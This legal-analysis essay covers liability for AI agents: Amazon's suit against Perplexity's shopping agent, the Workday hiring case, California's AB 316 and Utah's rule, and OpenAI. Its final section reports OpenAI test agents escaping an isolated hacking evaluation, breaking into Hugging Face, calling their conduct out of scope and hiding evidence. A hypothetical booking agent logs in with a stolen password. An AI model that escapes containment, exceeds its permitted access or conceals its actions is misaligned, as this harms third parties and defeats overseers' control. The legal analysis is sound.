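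Amazon attacked the comparison when it asked for a rehearing before 11 judges. A user can say "order paper towels" without naming a shop. According to the petition, which MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes, Perplexity's system then directs the assistant into the Amazon store, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. Chrome, by contrast, opens the address a user types or the link they click. Amazon argued that Perplexity's user never chose to visit Amazon and that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

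This is the best objection to the ruling, because it concerns the choice that makes a visit someone's own. The panel's definition of access, however, separates choosing a destination from entering it. Someone who asks a taxi driver to take her to a good restaurant still walks in herself. The analogy is harder to apply to Comet, because the user's computer enters the site on instructions from Perplexity.

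Suppose the agent runs entirely on its developer's servers. The customer gives the developer her password, and the developer's data centre sends the requests to Amazon. The fourth premise no longer holds, and the case looks much more like *Power Ventures*. Goldman points to a copyright case that might still help the developer. Cablevision ran a remote video recorder on its own equipment, but the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That case concerned a different statute and came from another circuit, so *Power Ventures* would probably carry more weight in California. Two agents could then do the same shopping for the same customer, but only the hosted one would expose its developer to a hacking claim.

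A different problem arises when the user is absent as the agent acts. If a Comet user asks the assistant at bedtime to buy paper towels on Amazon once the price drops below ten dollars, it may buy them at three in the morning. The requests still come from her computer and she named the shop, so the panel's reasoning still favors treating the act as hers. Her absence shouldn't change that, just as it wouldn't for a scheduled bank payment. If she let the assistant choose the shop, Amazon's objection applies again, and it is stronger because she also wasn't there to see where the assistant went.

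The CFAA requires intentional access, and when an agent exceeds its instructions, possibly nobody has "intentionally accessed" the system. Suppose the user asks only for a price comparison, and the assistant finds her employer's password in the browser and logs in to a supplier's private site. The user did not intend to enter that site, and a tool cannot intend anything. On the panel's reading, Perplexity did not enter the site, and it probably knew nothing about the login. The supplier would then have to rely on other law, such as negligence, which also has to cover agents that act without any user's instruction.

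No court has drawn the line between these designs. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software. As he understands the facts, RMG also passed the brokers' requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. He suggests that a provider that does enough of this becomes the legally relevant actor, but the line is "undefined and currently invisible".

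### After the appeal

The panel limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA, to this assistant's dealings with Amazon and to the evidence so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

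Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on 18 August (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*), and the Ninth Circuit denied the petition on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the panel believed, it can attack the ruling at its weakest point without challenging the panel's reading of the statute.

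At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, as Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). Such a claim would fit the appellate reasoning, because employees are people and can enter a computer system themselves. By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). That ruling allows Amazon to try to prove these claims but does not decide the case.

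Amazon has meanwhile relied on its contract with customers. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and told users in a popup that continued access by an unauthorised agent would breach the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Those terms bind customers more clearly than they bind Meta, and few shops want to sue their own customers. Blocking is more practical, but the shop must first recognise the agent, and Amazon complains that Muse, too, fails to identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, but a smaller website may be unable to detect an unlabelled agent.

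### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and says that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

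Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But the three statutes he relied on define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, also of the Northern District of California, refused to dismiss the claims that depended on this wording. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding which applicants to advance and which to reject. If they had hired an outside recruiter for this, the recruiter could be liable as their agent, and Lin saw no reason to treat Workday differently because it did the work with software.

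Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet that only applies the filters its user has set, and whose maker takes no part in the decision. According to the complaint, Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. The agent in Lin's ruling was Workday, not its software.

Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it found workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His *disparate impact* theory survived. Under that theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody meant it to.

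In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a *collective action*, a suit that other people in the same position can join. The group covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's system declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday argued that its customers used the tools in too many different ways for one case. Lin replied that the applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in that period.

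Preliminary certification allows notice to go out to possible group members. After the parties exchange evidence, a defendant can ask the court to break up the group. Neither order decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and that allegation remains unproven.

### Two statutes, two answers

In the Perplexity case, potential liability under the CFAA extended only to the user. In the Workday case, potential liability extended beyond the employer that used the tools to the vendor. Neither court treated the software as a person. The results differed because the statutes prohibit different acts and cover different defendants.

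The CFAA punishes whoever accesses a computer. Access is a single act, and the panel attributed it to the user, whose browser had contacted Amazon. Discrimination law covers employers and explicitly includes their agents, so a court can hold both the employer and the vendor liable for the same rejection. Disparate impact claims, unlike CFAA claims, don't require intent, which makes them much easier to bring over the output of software that no human reviewed. The CFAA is also a criminal statute, which gave the panel a reason to read it narrowly that Lin did not have.

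Whether the developer's software makes the choices can therefore matter a great deal under one law and hardly at all under the other. Workday's software allegedly chose candidates, which made Workday a participant in hiring because hiring consists of choices. Perplexity's servers chose what to click, but this did not make Perplexity an intruder because the panel defined intrusion as entry. If Congress had written "whoever accesses a computer, or any agent of that person", Amazon could have argued that Perplexity acted for its users much as Workday acted for employers. Perplexity could still have pointed out that its users had permission to shop.

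The comparison is limited because Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether Amazon was likely to win on the early evidence. Workday could still lose its status as an agent at trial if the evidence shows that the employers made the real decisions.

### Ana and the hotel

Suppose American law governs Ana's case, and the hotel wants to sue under the CFAA over the break-in. The Perplexity ruling gives the hotel little reason to sue Ana. The login did not come from her computer, and she had asked only for a trip, so she neither made the entry nor intended it.

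The travel firm and the agent's builder are more exposed to liability than Perplexity was. If either ran the agent on rented cloud servers, its machines contacted the hotel directly, as Power Ventures' machines had contacted Facebook. The hotel would still have to prove intent. Power Ventures knew it was entering Facebook after a refusal, while the travel firm may not have known its agent was in the hotel's system. The hotel's claim would be much stronger if it had complained and the firm had let the agent continue.

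The hotel can't use *Mobley* to recover its loss, and Ana can't use it to recover the price of her ticket, because neither loss involves discrimination. *Mobley* would help Ana if she applied for a job at the travel firm and screening software from the same builder rejected her because of her age. She could then sue the builder as well as the firm, provided the software had helped make the decision and had not merely applied the firm's own filters.

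In both disputes the answer depends on how the system was set up, including which machine contacted the hotel in one and who set the criteria for rejection in the other. Amazon has far greater resources than Ana or the hotel, yet it is still arguing with Perplexity about what Perplexity's servers do.

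## Can a defendant argue that the AI acted on its own?

A company whose AI agent has done something nobody asked for might argue that the software acted on its own, so the company didn't cause the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own, but the statute still allows several closely related arguments.

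### What California removed

California bars this argument in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was at fault.

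If California law governed Ana's case, those three verbs would cover everyone behind the booking agent. The model developer and the agent builder developed AI, and the travel firm used it. Ana used it too, so if the hotel sued her over the break-in, she could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. She could still make the better argument that she had not been careless.

The definition of AI is just as wide, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. In *AB 316* (2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the definition covered systems ranging from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models, and that the bill applied to any civil action. But a state cannot remove a defence to a federal claim, such as one the hotel might bring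 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The forbidden argument is a version of *intervening cause*. In negligence law, a careless defendant can escape liability if an independent event broke the causal chain between the carelessness and the harm. For example, a driver who carelessly spills petrol may not have to pay for the fire if a stranger deliberately throws a match into it. A company that argues its AI acted on its own is claiming that its own software was a similar independent cause.

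### A claim with and without the defence

The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis members received before voting, gives an example in which XYZ Corp. makes AI navigation software for self-driving cars and advertises it as thoroughly tested. To save money, the company has skipped several recommended safety checks and never properly tested how the software handles construction zones. When a car meets an unmarked road closure, the software misreads the data and accelerates, and the car severely injures a pedestrian.

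The pedestrian sues for negligence and has to prove each element:

- XYZ owed a duty of care to the public, because it sold software that steers cars.
- XYZ breached the duty by releasing the software without testing it under conditions it could foresee.
- The breach caused the injury. The accident would not have happened without the faulty software, and road closures are common enough for XYZ to have foreseen this kind of harm.
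- The pedestrian suffered damage, including medical bills and lost wages.

Before 2026, XYZ could have conceded all the facts and argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. If a court had agreed, the pedestrian would have recovered nothing, however careless XYZ had been. AB 316 bars that argument, and the pedestrian wins by proving the flaws in design or testing.

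Suppose XYZ had tested the software on hundreds of road closures, as a careful company would, and the software still accelerated at this one. The pedestrian cannot prove a breach, so the negligence claim fails even though XYZ cannot argue that the AI acted on its own. The table applies the section to the arguments XYZ might try.

| XYZ's argument | Can XYZ still make it? |
|---|---|
| The software chose to accelerate, and its choice broke the causal chain | No |
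| XYZ tested the software with reasonable care | Yes, and if true it defeats the negligence claim |
| The brakes had failed, so the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of accident | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The carmaker should have fitted a manual override | Yes, and it could reduce what XYZ has to pay |
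| The software should bear part of the blame | Almost certainly not, because software is not a legal person or entity |

### When the agent's behaviour was a surprise

The first and fourth arguments in the table can be hard to tell apart because both rest on the fact that the agent did something its makers had not planned. Suppose the hotel sues the builder of Ana's booking agent for negligence in California. The builder is not allowed to argue that the agent broke in by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable builder would have expected a booking agent to log in with somebody else's password.

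The legislature's own papers are inconsistent about how far the ban reaches. In March 2025 the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff predicted that defendants would argue that an AI had "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose" (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316*, 2025). The bill then contained only the definition and the ban. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records a June objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an association of technology executives, that a court might read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. On 2 September the Senate added the list of permitted arguments, in nearly the same words as the objection. The final Assembly analysis still included the staff's sentence about foreclosing claims of unforeseeability.

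The enacted text should count for more than that sentence, because California courts turn to legislative history mainly when the text is ambiguous. On one workable reading, the section bars defendants from using the AI's decision as an excuse in itself but still lets them show what they could have known beforehand. The builder would then need evidence that it could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour, such as test results or the lack of earlier incidents with similar agents. Showing that the behaviour was unplanned would not be enough. The argument that the behaviour was unforeseeable should also weaken as reports of agents exceeding their instructions accumulate.

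The section does not require anyone to keep an action log. A company may still say that it doesn't know why its agent did something, because that is different from the forbidden argument that the AI acted on its own. This answer can be effective where the plaintiff has to prove the cause. The law firm Baker Botts, writing from the defendants' side, points out that companies with reasonable safeguards, appropriate testing and adequate documentation can still show that they behaved properly.

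### Why this is not strict liability

TechNet also warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm allegedly associated with AI. This is wrong for negligence claims, because a company like XYZ that had taken care would escape liability by proving it. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, regretted this. It wanted the state to create a liability regime for AI and acknowledged that AB 316 neither did so nor lightened the plaintiff's burden of proof.

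According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee expected that removing a defence could raise plaintiffs' chances of winning and encourage suits that they would not otherwise have filed. This could happen even though the burden of proof is unchanged, because a plaintiff who proves the same facts as before now faces one fewer defence.

The ban could matter more in a strict liability claim. In a product liability suit, the pedestrian has to show that a defect caused the crash. Without AB 316, XYZ could have argued that the software's independent action caused it, not a defect. The statute bars that argument but doesn't settle whether AI software is a product, as the Judiciary Committee's staff acknowledged.

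Section 1714.46 does not help a plaintiff whose claim requires intent if nobody at the travel firm meant the agent to enter the hotel's system. The firm can argue that it lacked intent without blaming the agent.

### Which company pays

The section bars every defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but leaves other rules to decide how the loss is divided. In the XYZ example, a court would compare XYZ's fault with the carmaker's under California's ordinary comparative negligence law. In Ana's case, the travel firm could blame the builder for leaving out a confirmation step, the builder could blame the model developer for a model that failed to follow instructions, and both could be right.

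Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted lawmakers to first work out how to divide responsibility among the company that trains the model, the company that builds an application on it and the end user. It complained that AB 316 "skips straight to the end to say what defendants may not assert". That is a fair description of the bill, but a weaker reason for keeping the autonomy defence, because blaming the software doesn't help a court decide which company is responsible either.

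The rule could be hard on a small company that adapts someone else's model. The original bill covered only those who "developed or used" AI, and amendments in April 2025 added "modified". Baker Botts reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, including companies that *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further for their own purposes. Suppose a three-person firm fine-tunes a large model to answer letters, and the model does damage because of something in its original training. The firm cannot argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. It can still show that it tested its version carefully, and the section lets it raise the fault of other entities, including the model's developer. But the developer probably holds the evidence of that fault, and it could be expensive for the firm to obtain.

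### Utah's narrower rule

Utah legislated first, with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. Under the act, a company that violates a statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with the violation (Utah Legislature, 2024). Margaret Busse, who headed the state's Department of Commerce, told a committee considering the bill, "You can't use AI as a defense". The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) gave the example of a chatbot that lies to a consumer to sell a product, and said the company would answer for the lie.

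The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) re-enacted the rule as section 13-75-102, and it has since moved to section 13-77-102. The legislature amended it again in 2026, but apart from a cross-reference, the wording is the same as in 2025. The current text, in the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, is designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, and can produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. A booking agent that chats with Ana fits this definition. One that works in the background without talking to her might not, although California's definition would plainly cover it.

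If the agent falsely told Ana that her ticket was refundable, Utah's rule would stop the travel firm from blaming the agent in a consumer-protection case. But deleting her photos involves no deception, so she would more likely need an ordinary negligence claim, which Utah's rule does not address. The 2024 act also did not let her sue under it. It left enforcement to the state, with administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Benesch. A court can now also order a company that violates the AI chapter to give up the money it received, and can direct that money to the people it injured.

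No other state appears to have copied either rule in 2025 or 2026, although a short provision in a longer law is easy to miss. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals in several states to make companies pay for losses from misleading customer-service chatbots, and to reject the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. These proposals would create liability for a particular kind of harm, whereas California only removed a defence. State laws against AI personhood also counter the argument that the AI acted on its own, by denying that an AI can be a legal person.

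### Was there an escape route to close?

The best evidence that AB 316 was redundant comes from the legislature's staff. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysts knew of no American case in which a defendant had argued that the AI acted on its own, and the only attempt they could cite was Air Canada's. Privacy committee staff called the defence "theoretical" and doubted that it would succeed. Companies sued over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or the claim that their chatbot was a service and not a product.

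Supporters did not want to wait for a test case. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, one of the bill's two sponsors, said courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner shop, and that the median appeal in California takes about a year and a half, not counting the trial. In its letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), the institute cited the Canadian case and developers' claims to free-speech rights for AI as signs of the arguments to come. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

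The bill is easier to defend as "simple" than as "powerful". The critics who called it premature also predicted that it would chill investment, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the defence it removes was worthless. But the supporters' case is also weak in the situation where the privacy committee's staff thought the bill could matter most, when nobody wanted the AI's action and nobody could trace it to a human design choice. A negligence plaintiff will then struggle to identify any careless act, so removing the defence does not save her claim. The statute helps her most where a company was careless and its AI then caused harm in an unexpected way. That is a narrower group of cases, though it may well include many of the accidents that agents cause.

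No court appears to have applied section 1714.46 as of 5 December 2026, although California's trial courts rarely publish their orders, so an early ruling could have been missed. Pending suits over OpenAI's agents rely on the section and may produce the first rulings. A court would then have to decide whether a developer that calls its agents' conduct unforeseeable is offering permitted evidence or raising the barred defense that the AI acted on its own.

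## Who answers when nobody asked for what the agent did?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported that an AI agent was responsible, but could not identify the model. On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

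In the earlier disputes, somebody wanted roughly what the software did. Comet's users wanted to shop on Amazon, and employers wanted Workday to screen candidates. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and no public information suggests that anyone at OpenAI picked the company as a target. Hacking statutes usually punish a person who acts knowingly or intentionally. Software is not a person, and the people who ran the test may not have known what it was doing. A court that accepted both points could find nobody liable under these statutes for the break-in.

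No court has yet ruled on who is liable. Two suits in California ask the question in different ways.

### A suit by an outsider

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought this was the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

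LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the state anti-hacking law. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

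LASST cannot sue directly under that statute, which gives a civil claim only to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked its systems. The obvious plaintiff is Hugging Face. Its head, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million and full records of what the agents had done, but had not sued when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face later indicated that it would not go to court, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, then decided that somebody else had to act, according to California Political Review.

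LASST therefore relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Violating almost any other law, including the anti-hacking statute, can count as an "unlawful" practice. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach, and that it has given three such briefings.

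That is a weak claim of injury, but it could still succeed. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent some 200 hours responding to the insurer's policy. An organisation may count such time as an injury if the practice threatened its existing mission and the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can reply that explaining the dangers of AI is LASST's ordinary work, so the breach did not divert it from other work.

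Suing under the Unfair Competition Law also limits what LASST can win, because private plaintiffs can't recover damages under it. LASST asks for none. It wants an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents that OpenAI develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Whitmer told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that he hopes such an order would push the industry to change how it develops AI. But the word "knowingly" weakens the order, because after another escape OpenAI could argue that it had not known, and the parties would have the same dispute again.

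LASST also invokes section 1714.46, a California provision that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The section applies where AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". OpenAI could respond that its agents harmed Hugging Face rather than LASST, and LASST would have to argue that the staff hours it lost are also a harm.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled by 5 December. A defendant in California often responds first with a *demurrer*, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim even if everything alleged is true. LASST's standing would be an obvious point to challenge.

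### The state's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. A public prosecutor does not have to show a loss of his own to have standing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems. It also alleges a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as safety.

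The state alleges that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control on more than 80 occasions during testing, a figure that the company itself gave Bonta's staff. Bonta refers to "80 known incidents", which does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The state says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions.

The state seeks penalties of 2,500 dollars against each defendant for each violation. It has named two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does" as placeholders for parties it may identify later. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be 400,000 dollars. But courts can find more violations in the same conduct when a company has misled the public. In a 2022 case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about 302 million dollars, calculated by counting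 misleading communications separately. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the hacking.

California may care less about money than about controlling how OpenAI tests its models. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state's suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

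Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem all the big AI developers had recognised. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This case, too, had no reported ruling by 5 December.

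### Knowing that agents may hack

LASST's hacking claim depends on what the law requires OpenAI to have known. Under California's Penal Code, a defendant acts "knowingly" if it knows the facts that bring its act within the statute, even if it doesn't know the act is illegal. Here the relevant fact is access to someone else's computer without permission.

OpenAI certainly knew that its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring that ability, but this is very different from knowing that they were breaking into a particular company. A railway knows from decades of running trains that somebody will probably die at one of its crossings, but nobody would say that it knowingly killed that person. If awareness of a general risk were enough, every developer that tests a capable model would "knowingly" cause whatever the model later did, and the word would add nothing to the statute.

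LASST has better evidence than general awareness. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports its claim that OpenAI already knew its agents were running amok. According to the complaint, the agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took the system they had compromised offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 July. If staff understood on 5 July that the agents had been getting out, restarting the tests looks much worse, because they would have known that an escape was under way or likely to recur, though not where it would lead. The dates prove little if staff thought they were repairing an ordinary fault.

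LASST also stresses that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. Switching them off is weak evidence of knowledge, because a test of hacking ability would measure little with the filters on. It is better evidence that OpenAI needed to isolate the test well.

A second route is *wilful blindness*, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that the defendant must believe a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The difference matters legally because ignoring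 a sign may be wilful blindness, but missing it is at most careless.

At this scale, people will rarely know about a particular act by an agent. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail and companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

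Under American law, the agents' own knowledge does not count as OpenAI's. The complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If OpenAI employees had written those words while breaking in, a court could treat their knowledge as the company's. But that rule applies only to people who act for the company, and American law treats software as an instrument. The appeals court in the Perplexity case took the same view of Comet's assistant.

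The Perplexity ruling helps LASST on a different point. The court in that case attributed the access to the user, but at Hugging Face OpenAI built and ran the agents and set their task, with no separate user involved. It is therefore easier than in Perplexity's case to decide whose act it was, though harder to decide whether anybody did it knowingly.

### Claims that need less knowledge

Negligence avoids most of this difficulty. If Hugging Face sued, it would have to show that a careful company would have isolated its agents better or waited longer before resuming the tests. It would not need to show that anybody at OpenAI knew of the attack, only that this type of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee hacking by agents on a hacking test. Hugging Face would still face the limits on recovering pure economic loss, since much of the cost of a break-in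 is staff time and investigation. Neither of the pending suits includes a negligence claim.

OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same challenge would be a poor defence to such a claim. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. OpenAI could also foresee a danger that every lab has identified.

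The nuisance claim focuses on the testing rather than the attack. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online. Knowledge still matters, but it is knowledge of the hazard rather than of the particular harm. In 2017 a California appeals court held former paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the hazard, even if they did not know which children it would poison. Bonta's complaint seems drafted with this in mind, since it accuses OpenAI of "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los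 Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The nuisance theory also has a weakness, because classic public nuisances, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, affect something that everybody uses. OpenAI can argue that its agents damaged particular companies, each of which could sue, and that a risk of future break-ins is too indefinite to be a nuisance. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, partly because it feared making companies liable for almost any social harm connected with their products. California's courts have been more receptive, but they have not had to decide whether an AI laboratory's testing can be a nuisance.

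Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can prove its deception claim by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving knowledge or intent. This may be the easiest claim to prove, but it would make OpenAI liable for what it told people about its testing and leave open who answers for the break-in.

### Judging an agent that has no intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a general answer in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and in their view today's AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability still required intention, a company could escape it by giving a job to software. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human with an AI agent should not reduce the care owed to others. They therefore propose *objective standards*, which do not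 depend on what the actor actually intended. A court can ask whether the conduct was reasonable, or it can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people and companies behind the software would bear the liability.

Suppose OpenAI had hired human security testers, and one of them had left the test network and stolen from Hugging Face to improve his score. He would have committed a crime, and the company might have to answer for what he did. On Ayres and Balkin's reasoning, using software instead of people should not put OpenAI in a better legal position.

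One reply is that the agents at Hugging Face did have an intention, if "intention" means having a goal and choosing steps to reach it. They made plans, pursued them over days, described the conduct as out of bounds and tried to hide the evidence. The record of their intention is more detailed than what a prosecutor usually has for a human burglar. A law that ignored this record would treat a planned intrusion as an accident.

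The reply is persuasive as a description of the agents, but it helps a victim less than it seems to. Even if a court found that the agents intended the break-in, the agents could not pay damages, and the court would still need a reason to attribute their intention to OpenAI. Ayres and Balkin's approach applies directly to the company. A judge can already use a standard of reasonable care in a negligence suit, but a legislature would have to amend a hacking statute that says "knowingly" before carelessness was enough to break it.

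### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced such a change on 1 October. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, with separate tests for two groups. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises them:

- *Operators* would be liable if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
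- *Developers* would be liable, criminally and civilly, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

The CFAA already punishes reckless damage, but only after an intentional, unauthorised access. The operator test would replace intentional access with knowingly running the agent, which is much easier to prove. It is less clear whose recklessness would count. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent acts "recklessly", although recklessness normally means that a person saw a risk and took it anyway. When Hawley outlined the plan a few days earlier, he spoke of users who deploy agents recklessly (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). A court could apply that version more easily.

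The developer test would change a case like Hugging Face's the most. OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack, so a court could turn directly to how well it isolated and monitored them. The test closely resembles negligence, except that breaching it could also be a crime. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "face prison time" for the damage. That is a severe penalty under a standard that covers what someone merely had reason to know, and defendants would contest it.

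RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion column, compares the bill to making a carmaker pay because robbers used its car to get away. The comparison fits cases in which a criminal directs an agent, but not the Hugging Face case, in which no criminal was involved and the developer itself was testing the agent. The column also objects that heavy liability could slow American companies in their competition with China, which is a policy question that the Hugging Face case cannot settle.

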